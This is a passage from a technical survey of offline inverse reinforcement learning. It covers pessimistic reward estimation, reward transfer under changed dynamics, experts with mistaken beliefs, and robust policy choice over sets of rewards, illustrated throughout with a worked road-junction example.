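| Walker2d | 0.57 / 0.05 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.49 |
| Hopper | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.79 |
| Ant | 0.38 / 0.19 | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.35 |
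| HalfCheetah | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.35 |

CLARE came first in eleven of the twelve comparisons and lost to IQ-Learn on Hopper with pure expert data. MOMAX never exceeded about 2% of the expert's score, which suggests that conservatism in the policy step alone was not enough.

The comparison with medium data is less impressive than it looks. CLARE scored within 5% of the medium-quality policy on Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah, and slightly below it on Ant, even though half of CLARE's data came from an expert. The baselines may also be weak. Behaviour cloning reached 2% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah with 10,000 expert pairs, although Chang and colleagues noted that one complete trajectory can be enough for it.

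In another experiment, Yue and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 2,000 to 100,000, half from the expert and half from the medium-quality policy. CLARE reached the expert's performance on every robot once it had enough data. Lowering $u$, which makes the method more cautious, improved the score in the test they show. However, the effect of $u$ differs between tasks, and they treat it as a setting to tune. A learner with only an archive cannot tune $u$ by trying different values in the real environment.

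They also used the learned reward to train a new policy by trial and error in the real environment. The policy learned well, and more steadily than one trained on the true reward, which they attribute to the penalty on risky behaviour. The recordings came from the same environment, so the experiment does not test whether the reward transfers to different dynamics. The results are from 2023 and the comparisons are with methods of that time.

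### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) also learns a single reward, but applies the caution in the planner. It solves a two-level problem. The inner level finds the best entropy-regularised policy for a candidate reward in a learned dynamics model, with a penalty for uncertainty. The outer level adjusts the reward to make the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible under that policy.

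The uncertainty penalty affects the inferred reward. Suppose that, in a variant of the junction example, the driver takes the main road on 60% of trips and the model chooses each road with probability proportional to $e^Q$. The main road's Q-value must then be higher by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. With the correct $q$ of 0.4 and no penalty, the learner infers that $x$ is about 0.19. With a penalty of 0.2 on the shortcut, it infers about 0.39.

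Cautious planning therefore makes the learned reward for the uncertain road higher. The method attributes the driver's reluctance partly to the learner's own lack of data, although the driver presumably knows the road. The reward and the penalty together reproduce the driver's behaviour, but anyone using the reward alone would overvalue the shortcut. If the driver never takes the shortcut, the likelihood keeps rising as $x$ falls, so the method chooses the lowest value of $x$ it allows.

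According to Kim and colleagues, the method's guaranteed error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, like that of their linear program. But the guarantee concerns the log-likelihood, which measures how well the learned policy predicts the expert's actions. It does not bound how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on random problems with 10 states and two actions, using 20-step trajectories and 200 runs for each sample size. They measured how far the visits of the optimal policy under the learned reward differed from those of the optimal policy under the true reward. Linear programming generally had the smaller error, and adding human comparisons of trajectories reduced it further. But in every state of these problems, one action gives a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9. Always taking the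 higher-reward action is optimal whatever the dynamics, so the test is weak evidence about learning with unknown dynamics.

The linear program's guarantee does not explain its success there either. With Kim and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, the guarantee's term for the unrecorded steps after the twentieth is at least 0.72, while even the worst policy loses only 0.1 under the true reward.

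## When the dynamics or the expert differ from what was assumed

A 95% confidence set for the dynamics contains the true dynamics in at least 95% of datasets, and it shrinks as the data grow. It accounts for estimation error, but not for a change in the dynamics after the recordings end or for misspecification, such as a false assumption that the expert chose well. In both cases, the learner can reach the wrong conclusion even when the set contains the true $q$, and recording more trips down the shortcut does not help.

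### Using a reward after the road changes

Suppose again that the council repairs the shortcut and $q$ rises from 0.4 to 0.7. A driver with $x = 0.5$ who stays on the main road now gives up 0.2 on every trip. A behaviour clone would stay on the main road, and so would a learner that explained the recordings with $x = -1$, because under that reward even the repaired shortcut is worth only $-0.3$.

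Neither learner made an estimation error. With $x = -1$ the main road is optimal in the original city, and a learner that knew the original $q$ exactly could have chosen this reward. The feasible values of $x$ run up to 0.6. Those above 0.3 make the repaired shortcut better, while those below 0.3 make the main road better, so even perfect knowledge of the original city does not determine which road to take after the repair.

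Metelli and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that every reward feasible in the original environment is feasible in the new one. Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee without that assumption. Their learner fixes a value function $V$ and shortfalls $\zeta$, puts the estimated dynamics into the formula for feasible rewards, and subtracts a penalty at least as large as the estimation error. With high probability, the estimated reward $\hat r$ is then nowhere higher than the exact reward $r$ for the same $V$ and $\zeta$. This property is called entrywise monotonicity.

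This inequality compares two rewards and does not involve the dynamics, so it still holds when the dynamics change. Let $\pi$ be a policy whose value falls by at most $\epsilon$ when $\hat r$ replaces $r$, and let $\hat\pi$ be optimal for $\hat r$ in the new environment. With all values computed in the new environment,

$$V^{\hat\pi}(r) \;\geq\; V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r) \;\geq\; V^{\pi}(\hat r) \;\geq\; V^{\pi}(r) - \epsilon.$$

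The first step uses the inequality between the rewards, the second uses the optimality of $\hat\pi$ for $\hat r$, and the third uses the choice of $\pi$. If $\pi$ is the best policy for $r$ in the new environment, a learner that trains on $\hat r$ loses at most $\epsilon$.

The smallest achievable $\epsilon$ depends on a form of concentrability that spans both environments. Zhao and colleagues compare how often $\pi$ takes each action in each state in the new environment with how often the recorded policy took it in the old one, and call the largest ratio $C$. If 1% of the recorded drivers took the shortcut, $C$ is 100 for the policy "always take the shortcut" in the repaired city. If nobody took it, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. For small $\epsilon$, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to $C/\epsilon^2$.

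At the junction, $\zeta = 0.1$ gives the exact reward $x = 0.5$. Suppose 100 people have taken the shortcut and 40 arrived on time. If we use the Hoeffding margin of 0.136 as the penalty and ignore the much smaller penalty on the main road, the learner estimates $x$ at 0.364. The repaired shortcut is worth 1.064, so the learner changes route. With only 20 trips, 8 of them on time, the penalty is 0.304, so the repaired shortcut is worth 0.896 and the learner stays on the main road.

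But the guarantee compares policies under $r$, which may not be the expert's own reward. Setting $\zeta = 1.6$ gives $x = -1$, and a learner that stays on the main road loses nothing under that reward. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether $\zeta$ is 0.1 or 1.6. The result limits the loss from estimation error when a learner uses an explanation in a new environment, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner picked the right explanation.

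### Rewards that transfer under the expert's own values

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) set a stricter standard in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a reward $\epsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if, in each one, the optimal policy for that reward earns a total within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, measured by the expert's own reward. If we leave aside their model's preference for randomness, $x = -1$ is not 0.1-transferable to the repaired city, because it leaves the driver 0.2 short of the best possible total.

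They study entropy-regularised experts, whose action frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Suppose the learner knows $q$ but not $v$, the value of arriving on time. The main road's advantage over the shortcut is

$$v - (x + qv) = (1-q)v - x.$$

For the true values $v = 1$ and $x = 0.5$, the advantage is 0.1. A driver with $v = -1$ and $x = -0.7$, who would rather be late, has the same advantage and behaves the same way. If $q$ rises slightly to 0.41, the advantage is 0.09 under the true reward and 0.11 under the reversed one, so the drivers still behave almost identically. If $q$ rises to 0.7, the advantage is $-0.2$ under the true reward and 0.4 under the reversed one, so the drivers favour different roads. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, under suitable conditions, a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics.

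For transfer to arbitrary dynamics, earlier theory required demonstrations in two environments that satisfy a rank condition. Under this condition, every change to the reward other than adding a constant is detectable in at least one of the environments. That is enough if the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly, but the junction shows that it is not enough with finite data. If the second city has a $q$ of 0.41, the advantages in the two cities differ by $0.01v$. Even with 80,000 trips in each city, the standard error of this difference is about 0.01, as large as the difference itself when $v$ is 1, so a fairly ordinary sampling error could reverse the estimated sign of $v$. If the second city has a $q$ of 0.9 instead, the advantages differ by $0.5v$, and the same number of trips gives an estimate of $v$ with a standard error of about 0.02.

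Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a similar failure with two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0. In one environment the actions have no effect, so the expert acts at random. In another, one action in the zero-reward state raises the chance of staying there by $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every positive $\beta$, but when $\beta$ is small, both experts are also nearly optimal under the reversed reward. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in the rewarding state. With their discount factor of 0.9, an agent with the true reward stays about 66% of the time, and one with the reversed reward about 36%.

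They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with angles that measure how different the two environments are. If the environments differ enough and both experts are close enough to optimal under the learned reward, that reward transfers to any dynamics.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a related measure to decide where to collect data. For rewards that are linear in known features, it bounds the loss in an environment by the product of two factors. The first reflects sampling noise and is smaller when the learner collects more demonstrations each time it chooses an environment. The second is large when behaviour in that environment depends on parts of the reward that the demonstrations have left uncertain, and it shrinks as further demonstrations reduce that uncertainty. The learner first collects demonstrations in each available environment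 in turn, then repeatedly chooses the environment with the largest second factor. After $n$ rounds, the loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$, at a rate that does not depend on how many there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with.

For environments outside the available set, the bound contains an additional error that more demonstrations do not remove. A learner with recordings from one expert faces this error whenever the road changes, because its recordings come from one set of dynamics and it cannot request others.

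### Demonstrations from a different environment

The learner's dynamics can differ from the expert's from the start. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang et al., 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car that learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. The learner knows its own dynamics but not the expert's, and sees only how often the expert visits each state. It looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often in its own environment as the expert did, together with a reward that produces this policy. The reward depends only on the state, because the right action for a given goal can differ between environments.

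Matching the expert's visits can make the learner copy the expert's bad luck. Suppose the driver cares only about arriving on time, and the main road gets the expert there on time on 90% of trips. The learner always arrives on time by the main road and, for now, always arrives late by the shortcut. To be late as often as the expert, the learner must take the shortcut on 10% of trips, although the expert never chose to be late. If the main road instead got the learner there on time on only 80% of trips, no policy could match the expert, so the problem would have no solution.

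Viano and colleagues bound the loss from the mismatch. They compare this learner with one that learns from an expert in the learner's own environment. Let $d$ be the largest L1 distance between the two environments' next-state distributions for any state and action, and $R$ the largest absolute reward. The two learners' total rewards in the learner's environment differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d.$$

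They describe the bound as tight and support this with an example that has the same structure as the late driver's. One action leads to a state worth 1 per step forever, except that in the expert's environment it fails with probability $\epsilon$. The other always leads to a state worth $-1$ per step forever. The loss is $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$ with $d = 2\epsilon$, so it grows linearly with the mismatch but is smaller than the bound by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the learner loses 1.8, while the bound is 18, which is the difference in value between the best and worst policies in the example.

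Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ and makes the worst available move. The learner adjusts the reward until its and the opponent's combined visits match the expert's. After training, the learner acts alone. In the example, an opponent of strength 0.1 causes exactly the failures that the expert suffered by bad luck. The learner then has no reason to choose the bad action, and the loss disappears.

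The opponent represents a set of possible dynamics around the learner's own, but it is weaker than the worst member of that set because it can only use actions available in the learner's environment. If the shortcut is on time 40% of the time, an opponent of strength 0.1 makes the driver late on only 6% of trips. The learner must account for the remaining 4%, so it takes the shortcut on about 7% of the decisions it controls. Without an opponent it would do so on 17%, so the opponent reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

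The general bound for the robust method adds a term for the opponent's strength:

$$\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\gamma d + 2(1-\alpha)\right).$$

In the example it is 38, more than twice the bound for the ordinary method, although the actual loss is zero. The evidence for the robust method therefore comes from such examples and from experiments.

Viano and colleagues tested the robust method in five grid environments, where the agent moves one cell at a time. Each move had a small probability of taking the agent to a random cell, ranging from 0 to 0.2 for the expert and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner. As the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, the ordinary method did worse, while the robust one stayed closer to a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method was sometimes slightly worse. A version for continuous states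 and actions also beat its ordinary counterpart, averaged over five runs.

The main comparison shows results for the best-performing of four opponent strengths. Choosing that strength requires measuring performance under the true reward, which the learner does not have. The two environments also differed only in the amount of random noise, so the experiments do not test a change in where one particular action leads, as happens when a road is repaired.

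### An expert with false beliefs

An expert can also act in the learner's own environment but misjudge it. The recorded transitions are then correct, but the recorded choices are not the best ones for the expert's reward. Suppose the driver values the shortcut at $x = 0.7$ and believes that $q$ is 0.1. The driver therefore estimates the shortcut's value at 0.8 and takes the main road. With the true $q$ of 0.4, the shortcut is worth 1.1, so the driver loses 0.1 on every trip.

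The driver's own reward is now outside the feasible set, which stops at 0.6. The table shows the inner and outer sets estimated from the 95% Hoeffding interval for $q$, assuming exactly 40% of the recorded trips down the shortcut were on time.

| Trips down the shortcut | Inner set | Outer set | Is $x = 0.7$ in the outer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x \leq 0$ | $x \leq 1$ | Yes |
| 100 | $x \leq 0.464$ | $x \leq 0.736$ | Yes |
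| 1,000 | $x \leq 0.557$ | $x \leq 0.643$ | No |
| 10,000 | $x \leq 0.586$ | $x \leq 0.614$ | No |

With few trips, the margin for estimation error happens to be large enough to cover the driver's mistake too. From 185 trips onwards it is too small, and more data make the learner more certain of a false conclusion. Allowing for chance variation in the share of punctual trips, the learner wrongly rules out the driver's reward about 24% of the time after 100 trips and more than 99.9% of the time after 1,000.

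Lazzati and colleagues define inclusion monotonicity as the guarantee that, with high probability, the feasible set contains the estimated inner set and lies inside the estimated outer set. Both inclusions hold in every row of the table, so the confidence set has not failed here. The mistake is assuming that the driver's reward is feasible in the true environment, and the trips provide no evidence about whether it is.

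The harm the mistake does depends partly on how much reward the expert loses because of it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state that their transfer results still hold for a suboptimal expert, with an additional error term. The paper on active learning reports the same for an expert whose degree of randomness the learner has misjudged, with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. An expert who is nearly optimal despite a false belief therefore adds little error to these bounds. But more demonstrations do not shrink this error, and a learner that does not know the expert's reward cannot directly measure how suboptimal the expert is.

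The learner could try to infer the driver's belief along with the reward. Let $b$ be the probability that the driver assigns to arriving on time by the shortcut. A driver who always takes the main road reveals only that $x + b \leq 1$. A driver who mixes the roads reveals the sum $x + b$, but not $x$ and $b$ separately. In the earlier variant where the driver takes the main road on 60% of trips, $x + b$ is about 0.59. If the driver's belief is accurate at 0.4, $x is about 0.19$, and if it is mistaken at 0.1, $x$ is about 0.49. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on every future trip until the driver's belief changes.

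Assuming that the driver's belief is within 0.1 of the truth narrows $x$ to between about 0.09 and 0.29. More trips would not narrow this range further, because its width comes entirely from the assumption. Viano and colleagues mention methods that estimate the expert's dynamics from the demonstrations or from additional information before learning the reward. They note that these estimates have limited accuracy, so some mismatch remains, and suggest combining these methods with the robust one.

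### Widening the set

One remedy is to add an allowance $w$ for the expert's false beliefs to the margin for estimation error. If the estimate of $q$ is $\hat q$ and the margin after $n$ trips is $m_n$, the sets become

$$\text{inner: } x \leq 1 - \hat q - m_n - w, \qquad \text{outer: } x \leq 1 - \hat q + m_n + w,$$

with any implied probability cut off at 0 or 1. The margin shrinks as trips accumulate and the allowance does not. If the driver's belief is within $w$ of the truth and the interval for $q$ is valid, the outer set contains the driver's reward however large $n$ becomes.

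An allowance of 0.3 matches the driver's actual error. With it, the inner set stops at 0.257 and the outer set at 0.943 after 1,000 trips, compared with 0.557 and 0.643 without it. With no trips, the limits would be 0 and 1. In this case an allowance of 0.1 would be enough to keep $x = 0.7$ in the outer set, but a learner could know that only if it already knew the driver's reward.

The wider interval describes what the driver may have believed, and the learner should not use it to plan. If other evidence showed that $x$ was 0.7, a learner that had recorded 1,000 trips would do best to take the shortcut, even though the driver never did. If it also planned against the wider interval, it would have to allow for a $q$ as low as 0.057. The shortcut would then be worth only 0.757, and the learner would repeat the driver's mistake. The interval for planning needs to cover only estimation error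 and any change in the roads since the recordings.

Another way to allow for mistakes is to accept rewards under which the expert falls up to $\Delta$ short of the best total, as in the reward compatibility approach. At the junction, a threshold of 0.1 raises the limit on $x$ from 0.6 to 0.7 when $q$ is known. The threshold limits how much reward the expert's mistakes can lose, whatever their cause, so it also covers carelessness and habit. The approach fails if the mistakes lose more than $\Delta$. A driver with $x = 0.85$ who believes that $q$ is 0.1 also takes the main road, but loses 0.25 per trip, so a threshold of 0.1 rules out that driver's reward.

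Both remedies require a number that the recordings do not provide. Viano and colleagues must also choose such a number, the strength of their opponent. In their experiments, losses grew linearly with the mismatch when the opponent was too weak, as they do with the ordinary method, and performance fell slightly when it was too strong. They recommend setting the strength to half the L1 distance between the learner's dynamics and a rough estimate of the expert's. For an expert who is mistaken about the dynamics, the estimate would have to be of what the expert believes the dynamics to be, which the recorded transitions do not show.

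Unless the learner restricts the possible rewards, the data will never contradict its assumptions, because the zero reward explains every policy and the outer set is therefore never empty. Outside information can produce a contradiction. Suppose someone who knows the driver reports that $x$ is at least 0.65. After the 1,000 trips in the table, the outer set stops at 0.643, so no value of $x$ remains. The learner then knows that something is wrong, but the cause could be the report, the driver's beliefs, or an unlucky sample of trips.

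Changing what the expert knows would be more informative. Suppose the driver sees the records of the 1,000 trips and accepts that $q$ is about 0.4. If the driver then switches to the shortcut, the driver's $x$ must be above about 0.6, and the earlier choice of the main road came from a false belief. If the driver stays on the main road, $x$ is at most about 0.6. This test requires an expert who is still available, so a learner with only an archive has to choose the allowance by judgement.

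## How much information caution gives up

An empty inner set and an outer set of all rewards are always valid, because the inner set contains no reward that fails to explain the expert and the outer set omits no reward that explains the expert. A learner could return this pair without looking at the recordings, so validity means little until we know how large the sets are.

Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge this trivial answer and therefore combine inclusion monotonicity with a requirement on accuracy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated inner and outer sets must be within a distance $\epsilon$ of the exact ones. They measure this with the Hausdorff distance,

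$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R},\hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\left\{ \sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\,\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r,\hat r),\;\; \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}}\,\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d(r,\hat r) \right\},$$

which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. In the simpler of their two versions, $d$ adds up the largest difference between the two rewards at each stage and divides the sum by the largest absolute reward in either. A learner that puts the limit on $x$ at 0.5 instead of 0.6 therefore has an error of 0.1. The trivial answer fails the requirement. The empty set has no nearest reward, and a reward with $x = 1{,}000$ is at a distance of almost 1 from the set $x \leq 0.6$.

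But an accurate answer can still be uninformative. Even a learner that estimates both sets perfectly cannot determine from the expert's recordings alone whether any $x$ between 0 and 1 explains the expert.

### How fast the undecided band shrinks

The table again uses the 95% Hoeffding interval for $q$ and assumes that exactly 40% of the recorded trips down the shortcut were on time. The last column gives the width of the band between the two limits, where the learner can neither accept nor reject a reward.

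| Trips down the shortcut | Inner set | Outer set | Undecided band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $x \leq 0.17$ | $x \leq 1$ | 0.83 |
| 100 | $x \leq 0.46$ | $x \leq 0.74$ | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | $x \leq 0.56$ | $x \leq 0.64$ | 0.09 |

Ten trips raise the inner limit from 0 to 0.17 but leave the outer limit unchanged. The learner can rule out a very reliable shortcut, but the interval still includes a $q$ of 0. Narrowing the band to 0.1 takes 738 trips, and narrowing it to 0.01 takes about 74,000.

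Some of this loss comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for small samples. For four punctual trips out of ten, an exact binomial interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.74, so the inner limit becomes 0.26 and the outer limit 0.88. This band is a quarter narrower with the same 95% guarantee. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% widens the Hoeffding band by only 44%, though it cuts the probability of failure by a factor of fifty.

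The closer a reward is to the true limit, the more trips the learner needs to settle it. The learner can accept $x = 0.5$ after 185 trips but needs about 18,400 to accept $x = 0.59$. The slowest cases also matter least, at least in the original environment. A driver with $x = 0.61$ who stays on the main road loses only 0.01 per trip, so wrongly accepting this reward is a small mistake.

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm for estimating the two sets from a confidence set, PIRLO (pessimistic inverse reinforcement learning for offline data), gives up some further information to save computation. A reward should be accepted into the inner set only if the expert's action is best under every model in the confidence set, but checking this requires solving a bilinear program, which is hard in general. PIRLO instead compares the lowest value of the expert's action across the models with the highest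 value of the alternative, and these two values may come from different models.

Suppose both roads lead to the same bridge, and the data put the probability of arriving on time from there between 0.5 and 0.9. The true probability is the same for both roads, so the expert's choice implies exactly $x \leq 0$. PIRLO's comparison lets the probability differ between the roads, so it can be 0.5 for the main road and 0.9 for the shortcut, or the reverse. Its inner limit is therefore $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$ and its outer limit is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Both sets remain valid, but the learner leaves values of $x$ between these limits undecided, even though the data are enough to decide them.

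### A test on highway driving

Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO as a sanity check on rewards from other sources. A reward in the inner set passes, a reward outside the outer set fails, and anything in between is undecided. They tried this on recordings Likmeta and colleagues published in 2021 of ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. Each trajectory was 400 stages long, and at each stage the driver could move left, move right or continue forward.

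The original recordings describe each situation by 25 features, such as the speeds and positions of the surrounding cars. Lazzati and colleagues reduced these to five: whether the left lane, the right lane and the road ahead were free, whether the car was changing lane, and its speed, grouped into five levels. This gives 80 states. They pooled the recordings of all ten drivers to estimate the dynamics, then treated each driver in turn as the expert.

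The experiments tested three rewards. The first gives positive values to the actions the expert took. The second is a hand-written driving reward that penalises having a car in front, having the right lane occupied and changing lane. The third negates the second, so it rewards what the second penalises.

| Reward | Drivers with the reward in the outer set | Drivers with the reward in the inner set |
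|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert | 10 | 10 |
| Hand-written driving reward | 6 | 0 |
| Its negation | 0 | 0 |

Of the 30 verdicts, 14 are rejections, 10 are acceptances and 6 are undecided. The rejections show that the outer set can exclude rewards in practice, and excluding the negated reward for every driver is the right result if people dislike being stuck behind other cars. The acceptances are much less informative. A reward that gives the same positive value to each of the expert's actions and zero to all others makes the expert optimal under any dynamics, so a learner could accept it without transition data. The inner set did not include the one reward that describes what a driver might want.

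Lack of data may be part of the reason, because PIRLO, as defined, estimates the dynamics separately at each stage. With 80 states, three actions and 400 stages, there are 96,000 combinations, and a single trip visits at most 400 of them.

The reduction to 80 states also weakens the test. Lazzati and colleagues note that it made the drivers' choices look more random, but the method assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and stage. When a driver's actions vary, the algorithm keeps only one of them. For example, a driver who changes lane only when the car in front is close appears inconsistent if the state records only that there is a car in front. The four rejections of the hand-written reward could therefore come from the lost detail rather than the drivers' preferences.

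Pooling adds to the difficulty. A driver who keeps a long distance and one who follows closely are in the same coarse state, but what happens next differs, so the pooled frequencies describe neither driver's situation correctly.

Lazzati and colleagues also removed samples in a corner case that the method's guarantee does not cover and that the coarse states had made more common. They report that without this step, even the reward for copying the expert would have dropped out of the inner sets. The experiment illustrates the three verdicts, but it cannot show how often the sets are valid, because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards.

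### Acting on a set of rewards

A learner that wants to do as well as the expert in the original environment does not have to choose a reward, because the expert's policy is optimal under every feasible reward and the learner can imitate it. The size of the set of feasible rewards matters only when the learner cannot imitate the expert.

Suppose the council closes the main road. The driver can take the shortcut or stay at home, which is worth 0. Assume the learner knows that $q$ is 0.4, so there is no estimation error. The expert's past choices then imply that $x$ is at most 0.6 but put no lower limit on it. If the learner assumes that $x$ is at least $-1$, the shortcut is worth between $-0.6$ and 1. If the driver's true $x$ is 0.5, the shortcut is worth 0.9.

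Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, choose the policy that compares best with the expert under the least favourable reward. At the junction, the expert's recorded total is 1 whatever $x$ is, so this means maximising the worst-case return. The learner therefore stays at home and gives up 0.9. Syed and Schapire largely avoid this problem by assuming the learner knows whether each feature of a situation is good or bad. If the learner knew that the driver liked the view from the shortcut, it could rule out negative values of $x$. The shortcut would then be worth at least 0.4, and the learner would take it.

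If the learner instead minimises worst-case regret, the shortcut is a better choice than staying at home. Taking the shortcut can lose at most 0.6, if $x$ is $-1$, while staying at home can miss out on as much as 1, if $x$ is 0.6. Taking the shortcut at random 62.5% of the time would limit the expected regret to 0.375.

Both calculations depend on the assumed lower limit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that without a bound on the rewards, the worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy. They add that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces. At the junction, if the learner allows $x$ to be as low as $-1.5$, taking the shortcut could lose 1.1, and staying at home becomes the better of the two. The choice changes at $-1.4$, and the learner cannot tell from recordings of the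 expert whether the right limit is above or below that. Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is also computationally hard in general.

#### Weighing the possible rewards

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that planning against the worst reward leads to nonsensical caution, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Ignoring risk is no better when a mistake could be catastrophic. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over rewards, which the learner gets by combining a prior with the demonstrations. It then chooses the policy that maximises

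$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi,R)],$$

where $R$ is the uncertain reward and $\rho(\pi,R)$ is the policy's expected total under it. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average total over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the rewards. The user sets $\lambda$ between 0, for full concern with the bad cases, and 1, for none.

If the learner starts with every $x$ between $-1$ and 1 equally likely, then after it sees the expert's choices, every $x$ between $-1$ and 0.6 is equally likely. The shortcut is then worth 0.2 on average. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it is worth between $-0.6$ and $-0.52$ under the worst 5% of rewards, so the CVaR is $-0.56$. The learner takes the shortcut when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.74. The table compares the rules for a learner that must pick one option.

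| Rule | Shortcut | Staying at home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case return | $-0.6$ | 0 | Home |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.6 | 1 | Shortcut |
| BROIL with $\lambda = 0.5$ | $-0.18$ | 0 | Home |
| Highest average return | 0.2 | 0 | Shortcut |

If $x$ could be as low as $-2$, all four rules would choose staying home. If the driver in fact hated the shortcut, with $x = -1$, the two rules that choose the shortcut here would lose 0.6. The rules differ in which mistake they risk, and the expert's recordings do not show which mistake is more likely.

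For a finite sample of possible rewards and known dynamics, BROIL can find the best policy in polynomial time with a linear program. The user can also measure each policy relative to the expert, which makes imitation the safe option where it is available. The follow-up paper *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that the learner can then copy the demonstrator where the reward is very uncertain and try to do better elsewhere. Doing better requires evidence that the demonstrator is not optimal, such as a person's preferences between demonstrations. If the expert is optimal in the original environment, the learner cannot do better there.

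#### What the average reward looks like

Maximising the average return is the same as planning with the average reward, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the individual rewards. The result depends on how the learner weights the possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the obvious choice, equal weight on all rewards between $-1$ and 1, is biased because it does not give equal weight to all behaviours. At the junction, 80% of the values of $x$ in that range favour the main road over the shortcut, so this weighting makes the main road more likely before the learner has seen any recordings.

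They replace the bounds on the rewards with bounds on the values of states and on how much worse each action is than the best one. Every deterministic policy then gets the same total weight. For an optimal, deterministic expert, the average feasible reward has a very simple form. Up to rescaling, in the states the expert visits it is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the expert's action,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

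This follows from the formula for a feasible reward, which consists of terms in the value function $V$ minus the shortfall $\zeta$. The new weighting treats positive and negative values of $V$ alike, so those terms average to zero. The shortfall is zero for the expert's actions and averages to the same positive number for all others. After rescaling, the average reward therefore depends only on whether the expert took the action.

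A learner can compute this reward from the expert's recordings alone, as long as they include every state the expert visits. If there are 50 such states and each appears on at least 10% of trips, 70 trips are enough to get the reward exactly right with 95% probability. In the original environment, any policy that is optimal for the average reward is also optimal for the expert's own reward.

In a new environment, the average reward mostly leads the learner to repeat the expert's recorded actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this reward on a grid of 100 cells where the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They then reversed the directions, so that the action "right" moved the agent left. The resulting policy was quite similar to one designed to match the expert's state and action frequencies as closely as possible. It tended to repeat the expert's actions in the same cells,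 even though those actions now led elsewhere.

For the driver, the average reward favours being on time over being late only because the expert visits the first state and not the second. When the main road closes, the average reward gives the shortcut and staying at home the same immediate reward. Any difference between the two options comes from how well they let the learner return to recorded situations. Averaging avoids the extreme caution of the worst case, but it does not recover preferences missing from the recordings. Lazzati and Metelli also cite earlier work showing that the corresponding reward for entropy-regularised experts can cause errors in new environments, and their equal weighting of policies may not hold there either.

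### When every option has a worst-case score of zero

Worst-case scoring can also fail when the learner has enough information to choose well. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that must pick a good response from several that a language model generated for the same prompt. Each response has a true reward of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The learner knows a class of reward functions that contains the true one, and has a training set of prompts with labelled responses.

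If the language model gives a good response with probability at least $\gamma$, then generating $\log(1/\epsilon)/\gamma$ responses, rounded up, gives the learner at least one good candidate with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For example, 15 responses are enough when $\gamma$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The pessimistic learner then keeps every reward function that agrees with the training labels and gives at least one candidate a reward of 1. It scores each candidate by the lowest reward that any remaining function gives it, and picks a candidate that scores 1.

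Sometimes this works well. Suppose the responses are numbered, and every possible reward function accepts all responses up to some number and rejects the rest. The numbers can differ from prompt to prompt, so the training labels give no information about a new prompt. But since at least one candidate is good, the lowest-numbered one must be good under every remaining function, so it scores 1 and the learner picks it.

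Another example has two possible responses, A and B. For every prompt except one, A is good and B may be good or bad. The roles are reversed for the exceptional prompt, and the learner does not know which prompt that is. Given a new prompt, some of the remaining functions accept only A and others accept only B, so both responses have a worst-case score of 0 and the pessimistic learner has no basis for choosing between them.

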